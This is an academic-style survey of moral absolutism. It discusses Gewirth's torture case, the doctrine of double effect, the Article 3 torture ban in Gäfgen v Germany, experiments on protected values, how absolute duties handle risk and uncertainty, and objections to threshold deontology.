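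Gewirth considered three defences of the claim that a refusal would not violate the rights of the people in the city, and thought that none was enough by itself. The first is that Abrams would foresee their deaths without intending them, but manufacturers who put carcinogens in food are responsible for deaths that they foresee and do not intend. The second is that Abrams would only let the people die, but someone who will not throw a rope to a drowning man is culpable too. The third is that Abrams would be respecting his mother, but letting thousands die when he could save them may show a lack of respect for them.

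Gewirth added the principle of the intervening action. Under this principle, a person is not morally responsible for a harm if their act or refusal leads to it only through the later act of someone else, who knows the circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Critics of Martin Luther King Jr. blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed his demonstrations, but Gewirth applied the principle and held King's opponents responsible. By the same reasoning, the terrorists would be responsible for destroying the city, and Abrams would violate nobody's rights by refusing.

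Jerrold Levinson published a reply in 1982, and Gewirth answered it the same year in *There are absolute rights*. In *Gewirth's absolutism*, Michael Green (2007) tests the principle on a case where the terrorists demand something much less important, that Abrams hop on one leg. If he refused, the terrorists' act would still come between his refusal and the deaths, so by Gewirth's principle he would bear no responsibility for them. That is hard to believe. Gewirth himself says that one should break a relatively unimportant promise if keeping it would lead someone to carry out a threat to kill hostages. So the fact that someone else would do the killing cannot be enough to make a refusal right.

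Green also asks what follows if Abrams gives in. His deliberate act would then come between the threat and his mother's death, and the principle seems to imply that the terrorists are not responsible for her death. One could restrict the principle to refusals to violate someone's rights, but further notes from Pomona College raise the question of why that restriction would make sense. The principle also doesn't help when the danger comes from nature. If torturing someone were the only way to stop a flood, no other person's action would come between the refusal to torture and the flood.

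A different premise in Gewirth's essay seems to support his conclusion better. He held that we may not protect some people's rights by violating another right that is at least as important, however many people are affected. On that premise, Abrams must refuse no matter who would be responsible for the explosion. If the premise is false, showing that the terrorists would be responsible does not settle what Abrams should do.

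Gewirth thought that Abrams and the authorities should try to save the city by negotiating while they search for the bomb. He also thought Abrams should expect that the terrorists might break their word or make worse demands. These are good reasons for refusing in practice, but a utilitarian could give them too, and they do not settle what Abrams should do if he knows that nothing else will save the city.

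### How absolute duties avoid colliding

If two duties conflict, at least one must give way, so at least one is not absolute. Absolutists therefore need to show that absolute duties never conflict with each other.

Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that duties cannot conflict. A duty is an act that is morally necessary, and two opposed rules cannot both be necessary, so if it is a duty to follow one, it is not a duty to follow the other. Kant thought that the grounds of duties can conflict, and that the stronger ground prevails. Later philosophers have given formal versions of the argument that duties cannot conflict, but it does not show that any duty is absolute. Ross could accept it, since he too thought that only one of two conflicting duties could be one's duty proper, and Kant's grounds look much like pro tanto duties. Kant's strictness about lying and promising comes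 instead from his view that certain duties permit no exceptions for the sake of inclination. He would still have to explain why telling the truth never requires breaking a promise.

The usual way to avoid conflicts between absolute duties is to confine them to prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that our categorical obligations are usually negative. A person can obey bans on killing, torture and rape all at once by doing none of these things, but someone with a duty to save every drowning swimmer may be unable to save two at opposite ends of a lake. Wording a duty as a prohibition does not always prevent conflict, though. Someone who has promised to be in two places at noon cannot obey "Never break a promise", whatever they do.

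Absolutists also distinguish between intended and foreseen harm. Under the Catholic doctrine of double effect, one must never intend the death of an innocent person, either as an end or as a means, but one may sometimes cause it as a side effect of pursuing a sufficiently important good. In Philippa Foot's example, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer only between a track with five people on it and a track with one. If he has an absolute duty not to kill, he seems certain to break it whichever way he steers. But if his absolute duty is not to intend anyone's death, he can steer towards the one person without breaking it, since he does not intend that person to die and would be glad if they jumped clear. Because a person can always refrain from intending a death, duties of this kind need not conflict.

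The drawback is that the absolute duty covers much less. Gewirth's food manufacturers do not intend to kill their customers either, so the wrong they do must come under some other duty. Some absolutists rely on what a person causes instead of what he intends. The Encyclopedia describes views on which removing a defence the agent had provided, redirecting a threat or hastening a death that was about to happen anyway does not count as causing a death in the relevant sense. On such views, a climber might be allowed to cut the rope to a falling companion who is dragging him down.

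Suppose a doctor believes she must never lie and must never reveal a patient's secret. She has promised a patient not to tell anyone about his infection. His wife asks whether he is infected, and will take silence or evasion as a yes. If the doctor says no, she lies, and if she does anything else, the wife learns the secret. Under the doctrine of double effect, the doctor can decline to answer, because she foresees that the wife will draw the right conclusion but does not intend her to. The patient may reasonably complain that he thought the doctor's promise ruled out more than intentional disclosure.

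Thomas Aquinas thought that a person could be in a position where anything he did would be wrong only through his own fault. Someone determined to act out of vanity will do wrong whether he gives alms for that reason or withholds alms he owes, but he can give up the vanity. Alan Donagan developed this idea in *The Theory of Morality* (1977). Someone who makes two incompatible promises must break one, but a consistent morality already forbade him to make both. On this view, if the doctor promised that nothing she did would ever reveal the secret, she did wrong by promising more than she could properly guarantee.

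That is plausible for reckless promises, but less so when someone promises carefully and gets into trouble because of something nobody could have foreseen. Donagan answered that we make promises on the understanding that keeping them will be morally permissible. But this avoids the conflict by writing an exception into the duty, so promise-keeping is no longer absolute in the non-trivial sense. Tracing a conflict to an earlier wrong also doesn't settle what the person should do now. The traditional advice, which Donagan accepted, is to choose the lesser wrong, and it is hard to see how to do that without weighing one wrong against the other.

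### The ban on torture in human rights law

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. It lists no exceptions, and governments may not suspend it even in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The European Court of Human Rights applied it to a hard case in *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010). In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped and killed Jakob von Metzler, the eleven-year-old son of a banking family in Frankfurt. When the police arrested Gäfgen, they still hoped the boy was alive. On the orders of the deputy police chief, an officer threatened him with considerable pain, and he told them where the body was.

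A German court convicted both policemen but gave them only suspended fines, partly because they had been trying to save a child. The European Court's Grand Chamber held that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not torture. It said that Article 3 forbids such treatment whatever the victim has done and whatever the officials' motives, even when someone's life is at risk. It also thought the fines were far too light. However, it found that Gäfgen's murder trial had been fair, because he had confessed again in court.

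Steven Greer argues that the case involved a conflict between two rights of the same kind, since the child also had a right not to suffer inhuman treatment. He doubts that the prohibition is absolute in law. Natasa Mavronicola replied to him in *Is the Prohibition Against Torture and Cruel, Inhuman and Degrading Treatment Absolute* (2017). Defenders of an absolute ban can answer as moral absolutists do. The police must not ill-treat a suspect, but their duty to protect a child is a duty to take reasonable and lawful steps, so they can fulfil both duties even if the child dies.

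A court could still weigh competing considerations when it decides what counts as inhuman. Treatment must reach a minimum level of severity to fall under Article 3, and the Court has said that the purpose and motive behind the treatment can be relevant to whether it does. If a good enough motive could make a threat count as less than inhuman, the ban would not be absolute in practice. In Gäfgen's case, the Court found the threat inhuman even though the police made it in the hope of saving the boy.

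The law can ban torture absolutely even if the moral duty not to torture is not absolute. A legislature might think that torture would be right in some very rare case, and still want a law without exceptions because officials would misuse any exception. *A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR* observes that almost all philosophical accounts of Article 3 are deontological, and that utilitarian accounts face the difficulty that one can always imagine an extreme case in which torture seems to do more good than harm.

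### Experiments on protected values

Psychologists have studied whether people who call a value absolute still treat it that way when challenged. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca gave that name to values that people refuse to trade for others, particularly for money. They proposed that such values come from rules about what one may do, not from concern about outcomes alone. For example, people who hold a protected value for forests say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not change what the company does.

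Baron and Sarah Leshner reported seven experiments on protected values in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). In the first, Leshner read thirteen situations to 50 students and asked whether each was unacceptable however great the benefits. The students said yes 57 per cent of the time overall, 28 per cent of the time for eating tuna if the fishing boats kill many dolphins, and 90 per cent of the time for a company dumping its trash in a river. Leshner then asked them to think of benefits that would justify what they had ruled out. They could do so for 53 per cent of their protected values, but they changed only about 10 per cent of their original answers.

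In the fourth experiment, 63 people answered questions online about eight values and later answered them again. In between, some had to think of counterexamples for all eight values, some for four and some for none. In the group that did this for four, the share of those four values that were protected fell from 48 to 34 per cent, while the share for the other four hardly changed. Answering twice therefore does not explain the fall. Across the experiment, people found counterexamples to about two-thirds of the 51 protected values that the researchers challenged. They gave up 17 of the values and kept 16 despite their own counterexamples.

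Most of these counterexamples involved sacrificing something to save more of the same thing, such as a few lives to save many. A person who accepts that trade rejects the principle that one must never cause a death, but she may still believe that no amount of money or pleasure outweighs a life. The experiment therefore gives less evidence against lexical priority than against rules without exceptions. Participants may also have thought of these counterexamples because earlier questions were about similar trades.

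In another experiment, Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being the US president and having to cut one of two government programmes. When both programmes served protected values, people saw nothing immoral in cutting either one in 66 per cent of cases, and thought both cuts would be wrong in only 7 per cent. In 23 per cent of cases they said such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 per cent when the values were unprotected. In two further experiments, people with protected values often accepted a small enough risk of the harm they had ruled out.

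Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That fits the people who changed their minds, but most of the absolute answers in the first and fourth experiments did not change. Many of the questions were about fishing, forests or public spending, and people might be firmer about torturing a child. That people say "never" too quickly is a reason to distrust the word in a survey, but it does not show that no duty is absolute.

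The evidence also conflicts on whether protected values are mainly prohibitions. Ilana Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias*, found in three experiments that people with protected values were especially likely to object more to harmful acts than to harmful omissions. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports instead that protected values were more often linked to obligations to act than to prohibitions. If that is right, many people treat obligations to act as absolute. Absolutists try to exclude such obligations, because two of them can require a person to be in different places at once.

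## Absolute duties when the facts are uncertain

A judge who believes it is always wrong to punish an innocent person still has to decide what to do with a defendant who is probably guilty. Philosophers' examples mostly avoid this problem by stipulating the facts. Abrams knows the terrorists want him to torture his mother, and Anscombe was writing about a man who clearly did not commit the crime. In real cases, people often can't be sure whether they would be breaking an absolute duty, and they need to know what the duty requires of them when they are unsure.

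In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that absolutists have no acceptable way to handle uncertainty about the facts. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can save them only by shooting him. We don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid us to shoot him if he isn't. Huemer points out that many absolutists, including Anscombe and Nozick, would disagree. He uses criminal trials instead, because the ban on punishing the innocent is much less controversial.

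### Three ways to treat a risk

An absolutist who forbade every act with any chance of breaking an absolute duty would forbid almost every act. Under this rule, if keeping promises were an absolute duty, almost any act would be wrong, because it might break a promise the person made years ago and forgot. A similar ban on risking the punishment of an innocent person would close the criminal courts, since evidence never makes guilt completely certain.

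The absolutist could instead forbid only acts that are certain to break the duty, and judge all other acts by their consequences. This would let the courts stay open, but the duty would almost never apply, because hardly anything is completely certain.

That leaves a cut-off somewhere in between. Suppose it is 5 per cent. An act with a higher chance of breaking the duty is wrong whatever good it would do, while an act with a lower chance may be right if it would do enough good. Now take two acts that each have an independent 4 per cent chance of breaking the duty. The chance that neither breaks it is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 7.84 per cent. The rule allows each act on its own but seems to forbid doing both.

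Criminal trials raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a court is 99 per cent confident in each of its verdicts, and the verdicts are independent, the chance that all of its first *n* convictions are correct is 0.99 to the power *n*. The risk of at least one mistake passes 5 per cent at the sixth conviction. By the sixty-ninth, the court is more likely than not to have punished someone innocent.

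### Whether two permissible acts can make an impermissible pair

Huemer thinks that the cut-off rule violates a plausible principle, which he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong: if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses matter in Huemer's example of a bomb-disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off if she cuts both. Her case is not a counterexample to the principle, because it is not appropriate to cut the red wire if she is also going to cut the blue one.

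An absolutist could reject Huemer's principle by saying that absolute duties apply to single acts and that a pair of acts is not a further act. But then the verdict can depend on how we divide up what someone does. If a judge signs six convictions on separate sheets, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, every act is below the cut-off. If he instead signs one sheet with all six names on it, that single act has a 5.85 per cent chance of punishing someone innocent, and the rule forbids it. The defendants and the evidence are the same in both cases, so it is hard to believe that the number of sheets matters. The absolutist has to explain why it does, or apply the cut-off in a way that doesn't depend on it.

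### Judging whole courses of action

One such way is to apply the cut-off to everything a person does over a period. The second 4 per cent act is then wrong for someone who has already done the first, so it is false that each act is permissible whether or not the agent does the other. Patrick Hawley defended a similar view in 2008.

Huemer replies that it would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Suppose that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the cut-off in our example. That is far more cautious than any real court, but if each conviction carried nearly that much risk, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would pass 5 per cent after little more than a thousand convictions.

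It is also unclear whose acts to add together. If we count everyone's, each conviction anywhere raises the standard of proof for the next. If we count each person's separately, a juror who has already helped to convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence may need 99 per cent confidence in the next trial, while a juror on the same jury who has never convicted anyone needs only 95 per cent.

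Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018) shows that the approach can also leave a person with no permissible option. In a simplified version of his case, a doctor must give one of two drugs to each of thirty patients. Drug A has a 90 per cent chance of curing any given patient, and otherwise harms them. Drug B cures exactly those patients whom A would harm. She should obviously give everyone A. But the chance that A suits all thirty is only about 4 per cent, so this plan has about a 96 per cent chance of harming somebody, and every other plan has a higher chance. If her absolute duty not to harm a patient rules out any course of treatment, taken as a whole, with more than a 95 per cent chance of harming someone, she may not carry out any plan.

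### Counting the risk to each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the cut-off for duties that rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. If the two 4 per cent risks fall on different people, neither person faces a risk above 5 per cent, and no one faces the combined risk of 7.84 per cent. In the courts, each defendant faces a 1 per cent risk of wrongful punishment, however many others are on trial. Considering each person's risk separately also removes the objection to the single sheet with six names on it.

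The reply works less well when one defendant faces several charges. A man convicted on six charges, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, has a 5.85 per cent risk of being punished for something he did not do, yet nobody thinks the court must drop one of the charges. Huemer accepts that cases of this kind are rarer, but he has a more serious objection.

Suppose the cut-off is 10 per cent, and a soldier in a just war can end it in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can destroy one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk, so the rule forbids him to shoot the brother and allows him to destroy a city.

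If Aboodi and colleagues added that one may never do what is certain to kill innocent people, whoever they turn out to be, the original problem would return, because a large criminal justice system is almost certain to punish innocent people. They would need some other difference between the courts and the bombing. The obvious candidate is that the soldier intends to kill the inhabitants of whichever city the computer picks.

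### The appeal to intention

If absolute duties forbid only intended harm, not harm that one merely foresees, an absolutist might be able to forbid every risk of breaking them. A pilot who bombs a munitions factory may not know whether civilians will die, but he can know that he doesn't intend them to. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be completely certain of their own intentions, since some may be unconscious. Huemer thinks the absolutist can deal with this by restricting the duty to conscious intentions.

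His own objection is that people often intend to harm someone without knowing whether that person is innocent. A judge who sends a defendant to prison intends to punish him and is unsure only whether he is guilty. So we still have to ask how likely it must be that the defendant is innocent before punishing him is absolutely wrong, and the same three answers are available.

The absolutist could say that the judge does no wrong unless he intends to punish *an innocent person*, under that description. Huemer replies with a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot can say that he didn't care whether the inhabitants were innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. Their innocence was no part of his aim, so the revised duty would not condemn him, even though his act is a standard example of what the doctrine of double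 effect forbids.

Huemer's objection works because the agent may not know whether the victim is innocent, so it has less force against a ban on torturing anyone at all. An interrogator who pulls out a prisoner's fingernails knows that he is torturing someone, whatever the prisoner has done, and people run almost no risk of intentionally torturing someone in ordinary life. Huemer allows that some duties might escape his argument in this way, though he doubts that any widely held theory does. In borderline cases, an interrogator might still be unsure whether the pain he means to cause is bad enough to count as torture. A ban on all torture also rules out the exception that Steinhoff would make for self-defence.

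### Rules that compare risks

Lee-Stronach thinks the trouble comes from forbidding acts without regard to the alternatives. Suppose a doctor has only two drugs to choose from. The first might cure the patient but is so dangerous that the doctor must never use it, and the second is certain to kill her. A fixed ban still rules out the first drug. Lee-Stronach proves that any theory will sometimes forbid the better option if it gives a verdict on every act, forbids some acts that are not certain to break a duty, and ignores the alternatives. He argues that Kant, Anscombe and Nozick did not hold such theories. His reading fits Anscombe's remarks on bombing, where she says that failing to consider other possibilities can turn a killing into murder, but it fits less well with what she says about the courts.

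Lee-Stronach's later article, *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends rules that compare the available acts. Under one of these rules, people choose the act with the best expected moral result and consider non-moral benefits only to break ties. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates a rule of this kind with three medicines for a fatal disease. The medicines have a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing the patient. If a death were infinitely bad, any chance of death would be infinitely bad too, so the three medicines would rank equally. The comparative rule avoids this by scoring deaths and lesser harms separately, and it ranks the safest medicine first.

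But the rule is extremely strict. If driving to the pharmacy has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone and staying at home has none, we may not drive there to relieve a friend's headache, or even a million headaches. Lee-Stronach and Smith both consider ignoring risks that are small enough. Smith shows that the verdict then depends on how we describe the possible outcomes. Suppose we ignore any risk below 1 in 5 million, and we pick a pill at random from a pile of 10 million painkillers, ten of which are poisoned. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which we may not ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, so if we treat the ten pills as ten outcomes, we may ignore them all. If we treat every pill as a separate outcome, we ignore everything that could happen.

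Smith proposes that we decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. A fatal accident on a short, careful drive would need explaining, perhaps by a brake failure. If a pile of pills contains some poisoned ones, picking one of them would not need explaining, so we cannot ignore that risk, however large the pile. We still use probabilities to compare the risks that remain.

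This also stops small risks from adding up, because on Smith's account "either X or Y happens" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If every wrongful conviction would need a special explanation, such as a conspiracy among witnesses, then so would the fact that at least one of a million convictions was wrongful. An absolutist could therefore allow the courts to operate. But this would mean ignoring the possibility of any mistake when, at 99 per cent confidence in each conviction, we should expect about ten thousand mistakes, which seems a serious drawback of keeping the duty absolute in this way.

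### Limiting how much the benefits can count

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can use ordinary expected utility theory if they limit the total value of the lesser benefits. The theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a death counts for 1,000,000 against an act, and each further headache relieved counts for less than the one before, so the total approaches 100 but never reaches it. Relieving headaches, however many, then can't outweigh a death. But a 1 in 12,500 risk of death counts for only 80 against the act, and relieving enough headaches can outweigh that.

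Suppose that two such acts would each relieve headaches worth 90. Together they would do less than 100 worth of good and carry a risk that counts for about 160, so we should not do both. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, since the second act would add less than 10 to the good done by the first, too little to justify its risk. But whether we may take a risk to relieve one person's headache then depends on how many other people we are helping. Smith objects that this gives different weight to different people's well-being, and Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, argue that limits of this kind cause many other problems.

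The limit is harder to accept when the benefits are lives. An absolutist who forbids Abrams to torture his mother, however many people are in the city, would have to say that beyond some point, saving another million people adds almost nothing. Lee-Stronach answers that the good a person does has its full moral value only if they don't do it by wronging someone. On this view, the lives matter as much as ever, but saving them by torture does little or nothing to justify the act. This explains why a limit might apply, but only to someone who already thinks that doing good by wronging someone reduces the moral value of the good done. A follower of Ross will say that the lives still count in full in favor of the act, even though the torture counts heavily against it.

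### Duties that apply to what a person knows

An absolutist can also hold that the duty does not cover risks, and that it forbids only punishing someone one *knows* to be innocent. We ordinarily say that people know things that are not completely certain, so this duty would apply more often than one that requires a 100 per cent probability of innocence. It would forbid a judge to convict a man he has helped to frame, but it would not require the courts to close. Huemer suggests that if it is wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, it must be wrong to set up a system that one knows will punish some. But one can know that a thousand convictions include mistakes without knowing that any particular defendant is innocent.

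The drawback is that the duty does not protect a defendant who is only probably innocent. If the judge thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the man is innocent, he presumably does not know it, so some other duty must explain why he should not convict. If that other duty can be outweighed, convicting the man might be right if it would save a city, but absolutely wrong once one more piece of evidence turned the judge's belief into knowledge.

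Huemer's alternative has no such jump. If an act that is certain to punish an innocent person has a weight of *W* against it, an act with a probability *p* of doing so has a weight of *p* × *W* against it. *W* can be very large, but enough good can always outweigh it, so the duty is not absolute. Huemer doubts there is any evidence for absolutism that this more moderate view cannot accommodate. An absolutist will answer that a judge who knows the man is innocent must not convict him, whatever is at stake. The problem of risk doesn't show that this claim is false, but it makes the claim difficult to extend to judges who are less sure of the man's innocence.

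## Duties that give way only when the stakes are very high

Many philosophers who doubt that any duty is absolute still think it would be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two others, or even twenty. They think the prohibition gives way only when obeying it would lead to something terrible, such as the destruction of a city. This view is called threshold deontology or moderate deontology, where "deontology" means the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Michael Moore's *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989) defends it. According to Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore thinks that once enough lives are at risk, killing or torturing an innocent person becomes permissible and perhaps required.

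In its simplest form, the view permits breaking a prohibition only if B ≥ T, where B is the harm that breaking it would prevent and T is the threshold. Suppose we count harm in lives and set T at 1,000 for killing one innocent person. The table compares this view with three others. The follower of Ross in the second row thinks killing one person is as serious as letting ten die.

| May one kill an innocent person to save… | 5 people? | 50 people? | 5,000 people? |
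|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist who counts only deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follower of Ross (killing one = letting 10 die) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold deontologist (T = 1,000) | No | No | Yes |
| Absolutist | No | No | No |

If the follower of Ross raised his figure from 10 to 1,000, he would give the same verdicts as the threshold deontologist. But a comparison that Moore credits to Joseph Raz suggests that they would still disagree about how wrong the killing is when fewer than 1,000 lives are at stake. Water can rise behind a dam for weeks without any of it going over the top. For the threshold deontologist, the number of lives at stake can likewise rise from 2 to 999 without making the killing any less wrong. The follower of Ross thinks each extra life brings the killing closer to being right, so at 999 the decision is close.

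Moore sets the threshold very high. He thinks almost all, and perhaps all, of the decisions real interrogators face fall below it, where the ban on torturing the innocent operates "as absolutely as absolutism". He can therefore agree with absolutists about nearly every actual case without having to say that we should let a city burn rather than torture an innocent person. This position will appeal to anyone who finds both verdicts obvious, but it gives absolutists no reason to change their minds about the city.

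### Fixed and rising thresholds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed threshold, which is the same for every duty, from a sliding scale, on which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. A fixed threshold is hard to believe. If it were 1,000 lives, it would be wrong to lie to save 999 people. If it were low enough to allow a lie that saves one life, it would also allow killing one person to save another.

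Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), put the idea into mathematical form. They want to keep the precision of economic analysis while adding moral constraints to it, and they propose "threshold functions" to determine when an act or a legal rule may infringe a constraint. A simple function of this general kind would make an act permissible only if

B > K + kH

where H is the harm to the victim, K is a fixed amount and k is a multiplier. Suppose a death counts as 1,000 units of harm and a broken arm as 50, and let K be 200 and k be 50. Breaking someone's arm then requires a benefit of more than 200 + (50 × 50), or 2,700 units, so it must save at least three lives. Killing someone requires more than 50,200 units, or at least 51 lives. A lie that does only 1 unit of harm requires more than 250, so saving one life is enough. The fixed amount matters most for wrongs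 like this lie, which do hardly any harm but still need a justification.

Other views are special cases of the formula. If k is 0, the threshold is fixed. If K is 0 and k is 1, the formula describes a consequentialist who only compares harms. An absolutist thinks no finite numbers are large enough.

Christopher Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that a single ratio of lives saved to lives taken can fit our judgments. We might feel that killing ten innocent people is justified only if it saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. It would then be wrong to drop an atomic bomb that killed 10 million people but saved the whole human race of 7 billion, because killing 10 million would require saving 10 billion. We could lower the ratio to 500 to 1 when there are millions of victims, which would allow the bomb. But suppose someone could achieve the same result only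 by killing the 10 million one at a time, saving 700 people with each killing. If we judge each killing separately, each is wrong because it saves fewer than 1,000 people. The verdict then depends on how we divide up the person's actions, which is also a problem for absolutists who set a cut-off for risk.

We also need to know which harms to include in B. In *Thresholds for Rights* (1995), Samantha Brennan leaves out trivial harms, so no number of minor headaches could justify a murder. She also requires that at least one beneficiary have as much at stake as the victim. Tyler Cook objects to this second condition in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (2017). In his example, a million people will each lose a thumb unless someone removes one person's arm. Brennan's condition forbids removing the arm because nobody else stands to lose one. But if one of the million would lose an arm instead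 of a thumb, the condition is met and the other people's thumbs count too.

Cook would count every harm, including headaches. He thinks that preventing a million headaches is some reason to commit a murder, but probably not a sufficient one. But if we simply add up the harms, some number of headaches will be sufficient. If a headache counts for a hundredth of a unit, the figures above put that number at just over five million.

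### The objection that any threshold is arbitrary

Alexander asks whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives, 20, 200 or 2,000, and why. Anthony Ellis had developed this objection in 1992, in *Deontology, Incommensurability and the Arbitrary*. In his example, hijackers threaten to destroy a plane with 400 people on board unless we murder someone. We can imagine a series of acts, from murdering one person to save one, to murdering one person to save two, and so on up to 400. A threshold deontologist will probably say that the first act is wrong and the last is right, so at some point murder must become right. Ellis argues that nothing could explain why this happens at one point rather than another. Murder is supposed to be wrong in itself, whereas saving people matters because of what it achieves. He thinks these concerns are incommensurable, meaning we can't measure them on a common scale,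 so we can't find the point at which one outweighs the other.

The simplest reply is that the boundary is vague. We can't say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but we know that three are too few and a million piled up are enough. Likewise, we can be sure about Act 1 and Act 400 without knowing where the change comes. This is a good answer to the argument that there can't be a threshold because nobody can give its exact number. It is a weaker answer to Ellis, who wants to know why the change comes even roughly where it does. We can explain the rough boundary of a heap by how people use the word, but that kind of explanation does little to justify killing someone.

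Cook replaces the single threshold with a range. Perhaps Acts 1 to 49 are wrong, Acts 50 to 100 are permissible but not required, and all later acts are required. He thinks this fits our intuitions, which are clear at either end and "fuzzy" in the middle. Cook recognises that he now has two boundaries to explain. He answers that they are not mysterious because they follow the points at which our intuitions become fuzzy and then clear again. But being unsure whether one may kill one person to save sixty is different from thinking that both killing and refusing to kill are permissible. Someone could be completely unsure about Act 60 and still be certain that it is either wrong or required.

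To find the boundaries, Cook would ask people for their considered judgments about many cases and take an average. He calls this democratic and would do it separately for each culture, so a boundary might be 50 lives in one society and 200 in another. Ellis had already objected that a person must be able to assess the morality of his own group, and that if everyone agreed on 50 but nobody could say why, it would be "an utterly bizarre mystery". Alexander would also want a deeper explanation, even if almost everyone's intuition favoured 56. Cook replies that people can revise their judgments after reflection and argument, and that threshold deontology is only meant to organise common-sense morality, so it can take people's intuitions for granted.

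That makes the method less arbitrary than simply choosing a number. But Cook excludes the answers of absolutists and strict consequentialists, on the ground that their intuitions contradict common sense. Because the survey leaves out people who deny that there is a threshold, it can't show that there is one. It is also strange to tell a victim that killing her is permissible because the average answer in her country is 50, when killing her would have been wrong across the border.

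### One more person at risk

In his other objections, Alexander grants that there is an exact threshold and considers what follows. He supposes that it is permissible to torture an innocent person only if this would save at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb, and the police begin to torture his innocent mother. The terrorist partly gives in and reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so it seems that the police must stop. In that case they have tortured her to save one person, which the threshold was supposed to rule out. The other 99 hostages counted toward the threshold, but the torture did not save them.

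Cook replies that the police should carry on. The torture is a single process that will save 100 people, and that justifies all of it, even when only one hostage is left. If the terrorist stops talking after fifty hostages have been saved, the torture was never permissible. This avoids Alexander's result, but it means the police may keep torturing the mother to save the last hostage, even though it would have been wrong to start torturing her to save him alone. The 99 people who are already safe gain nothing from further torture, so it is hard to see how saving them could justify it.

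In Alexander's second case there are only 99 hostages, all with one bomb. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving so close that he can't escape the blast, which brings the number to 100, and then torture the mother until her son tells them where the bomb is. The man may even be better off as a result, since he was already near enough to risk injury. Alexander adds that a threshold deontologist shouldn't count volunteers who put themselves in danger toward the 100. So the police would be permitted to torture the mother if they had tricked the man into moving, but not if they had asked him to move and he had agreed.

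Cook says it was wrong to trick the man, because the police used him to make it permissible to use someone else. That seems right, but it doesn't help the mother, because once the man is there, 100 people will die unless the police torture her. If he had wandered in by accident, nobody would have done anything wrong, yet she would still have lost her protection because of where a stranger happened to be.

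Threshold deontology may not be the only view with this problem. On any view on which numbers matter, one more person will sometimes make the difference. If killing one person is as serious as letting ten die, going from ten to eleven changes the verdict. The change is easier to accept there because the considerations on each side are almost equal, so neither choice is much worse than the other. A threshold deontologist can say the same if she thinks the lives gradually build up until they outweigh the wrong. She can't say it if she takes the dam literally and thinks 99 lives do nothing to justify torture while 100 justify it completely. Alexander's objection is therefore much stronger against the version of threshold deontology that differs most from Ross's view.

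His third case is about the number of victims. The police have the terrorist's innocent brother and sister, and torture both because they aren't sure that torturing one will be enough to save the 100 hostages. If 100 lives justify torturing one person but not two, whose rights have the police violated? A threshold deontologist could answer that it was wrong to torture both, just as a bomb-disposal officer may cut either of two wires but not both. But a wire can't be wronged, whereas each sibling seems to have a complaint, and nothing about either sibling makes their complaint stronger than the other's.

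### Whether the view is still a kind of deontology

Saul Smilansky argued in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?* (2003) that threshold deontologists are really pluralists, who care about both constraints and consequences and sometimes give priority to one, sometimes to the other. Suppose terrorists will destroy a city unless we punish an innocent person. Smilansky says it may be right to punish him, but nobody could decide to do it *as a deontologist*, because punishing the innocent is a paradigm of injustice. He thinks the label "deontologist" matters because it hides how pluralist common-sense morality is.

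Cook answers that the two concerns are far from equal. If it takes fifty lives to justify a murder, a figure Thomas Nagel once suggested, the constraint has something like fifty times the weight. The constraint also still counts above the threshold, since there is still something wrong about punishing the innocent man even when one should do it. But Cook thinks there is nothing wrong with letting the bad consequences happen below the threshold.

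A pluralist can accept that one concern weighs fifty times as much as another, so the ratio doesn't answer Smilansky. The asymmetry is a better answer, but it conflicts with the natural thought that if 99 people die because the police would not torture one, their deaths counted in favour of torture and the reasons against it were stronger. Cook himself says that consequences below the threshold "always count toward a threshold", which sounds like how a pluralist would describe them.

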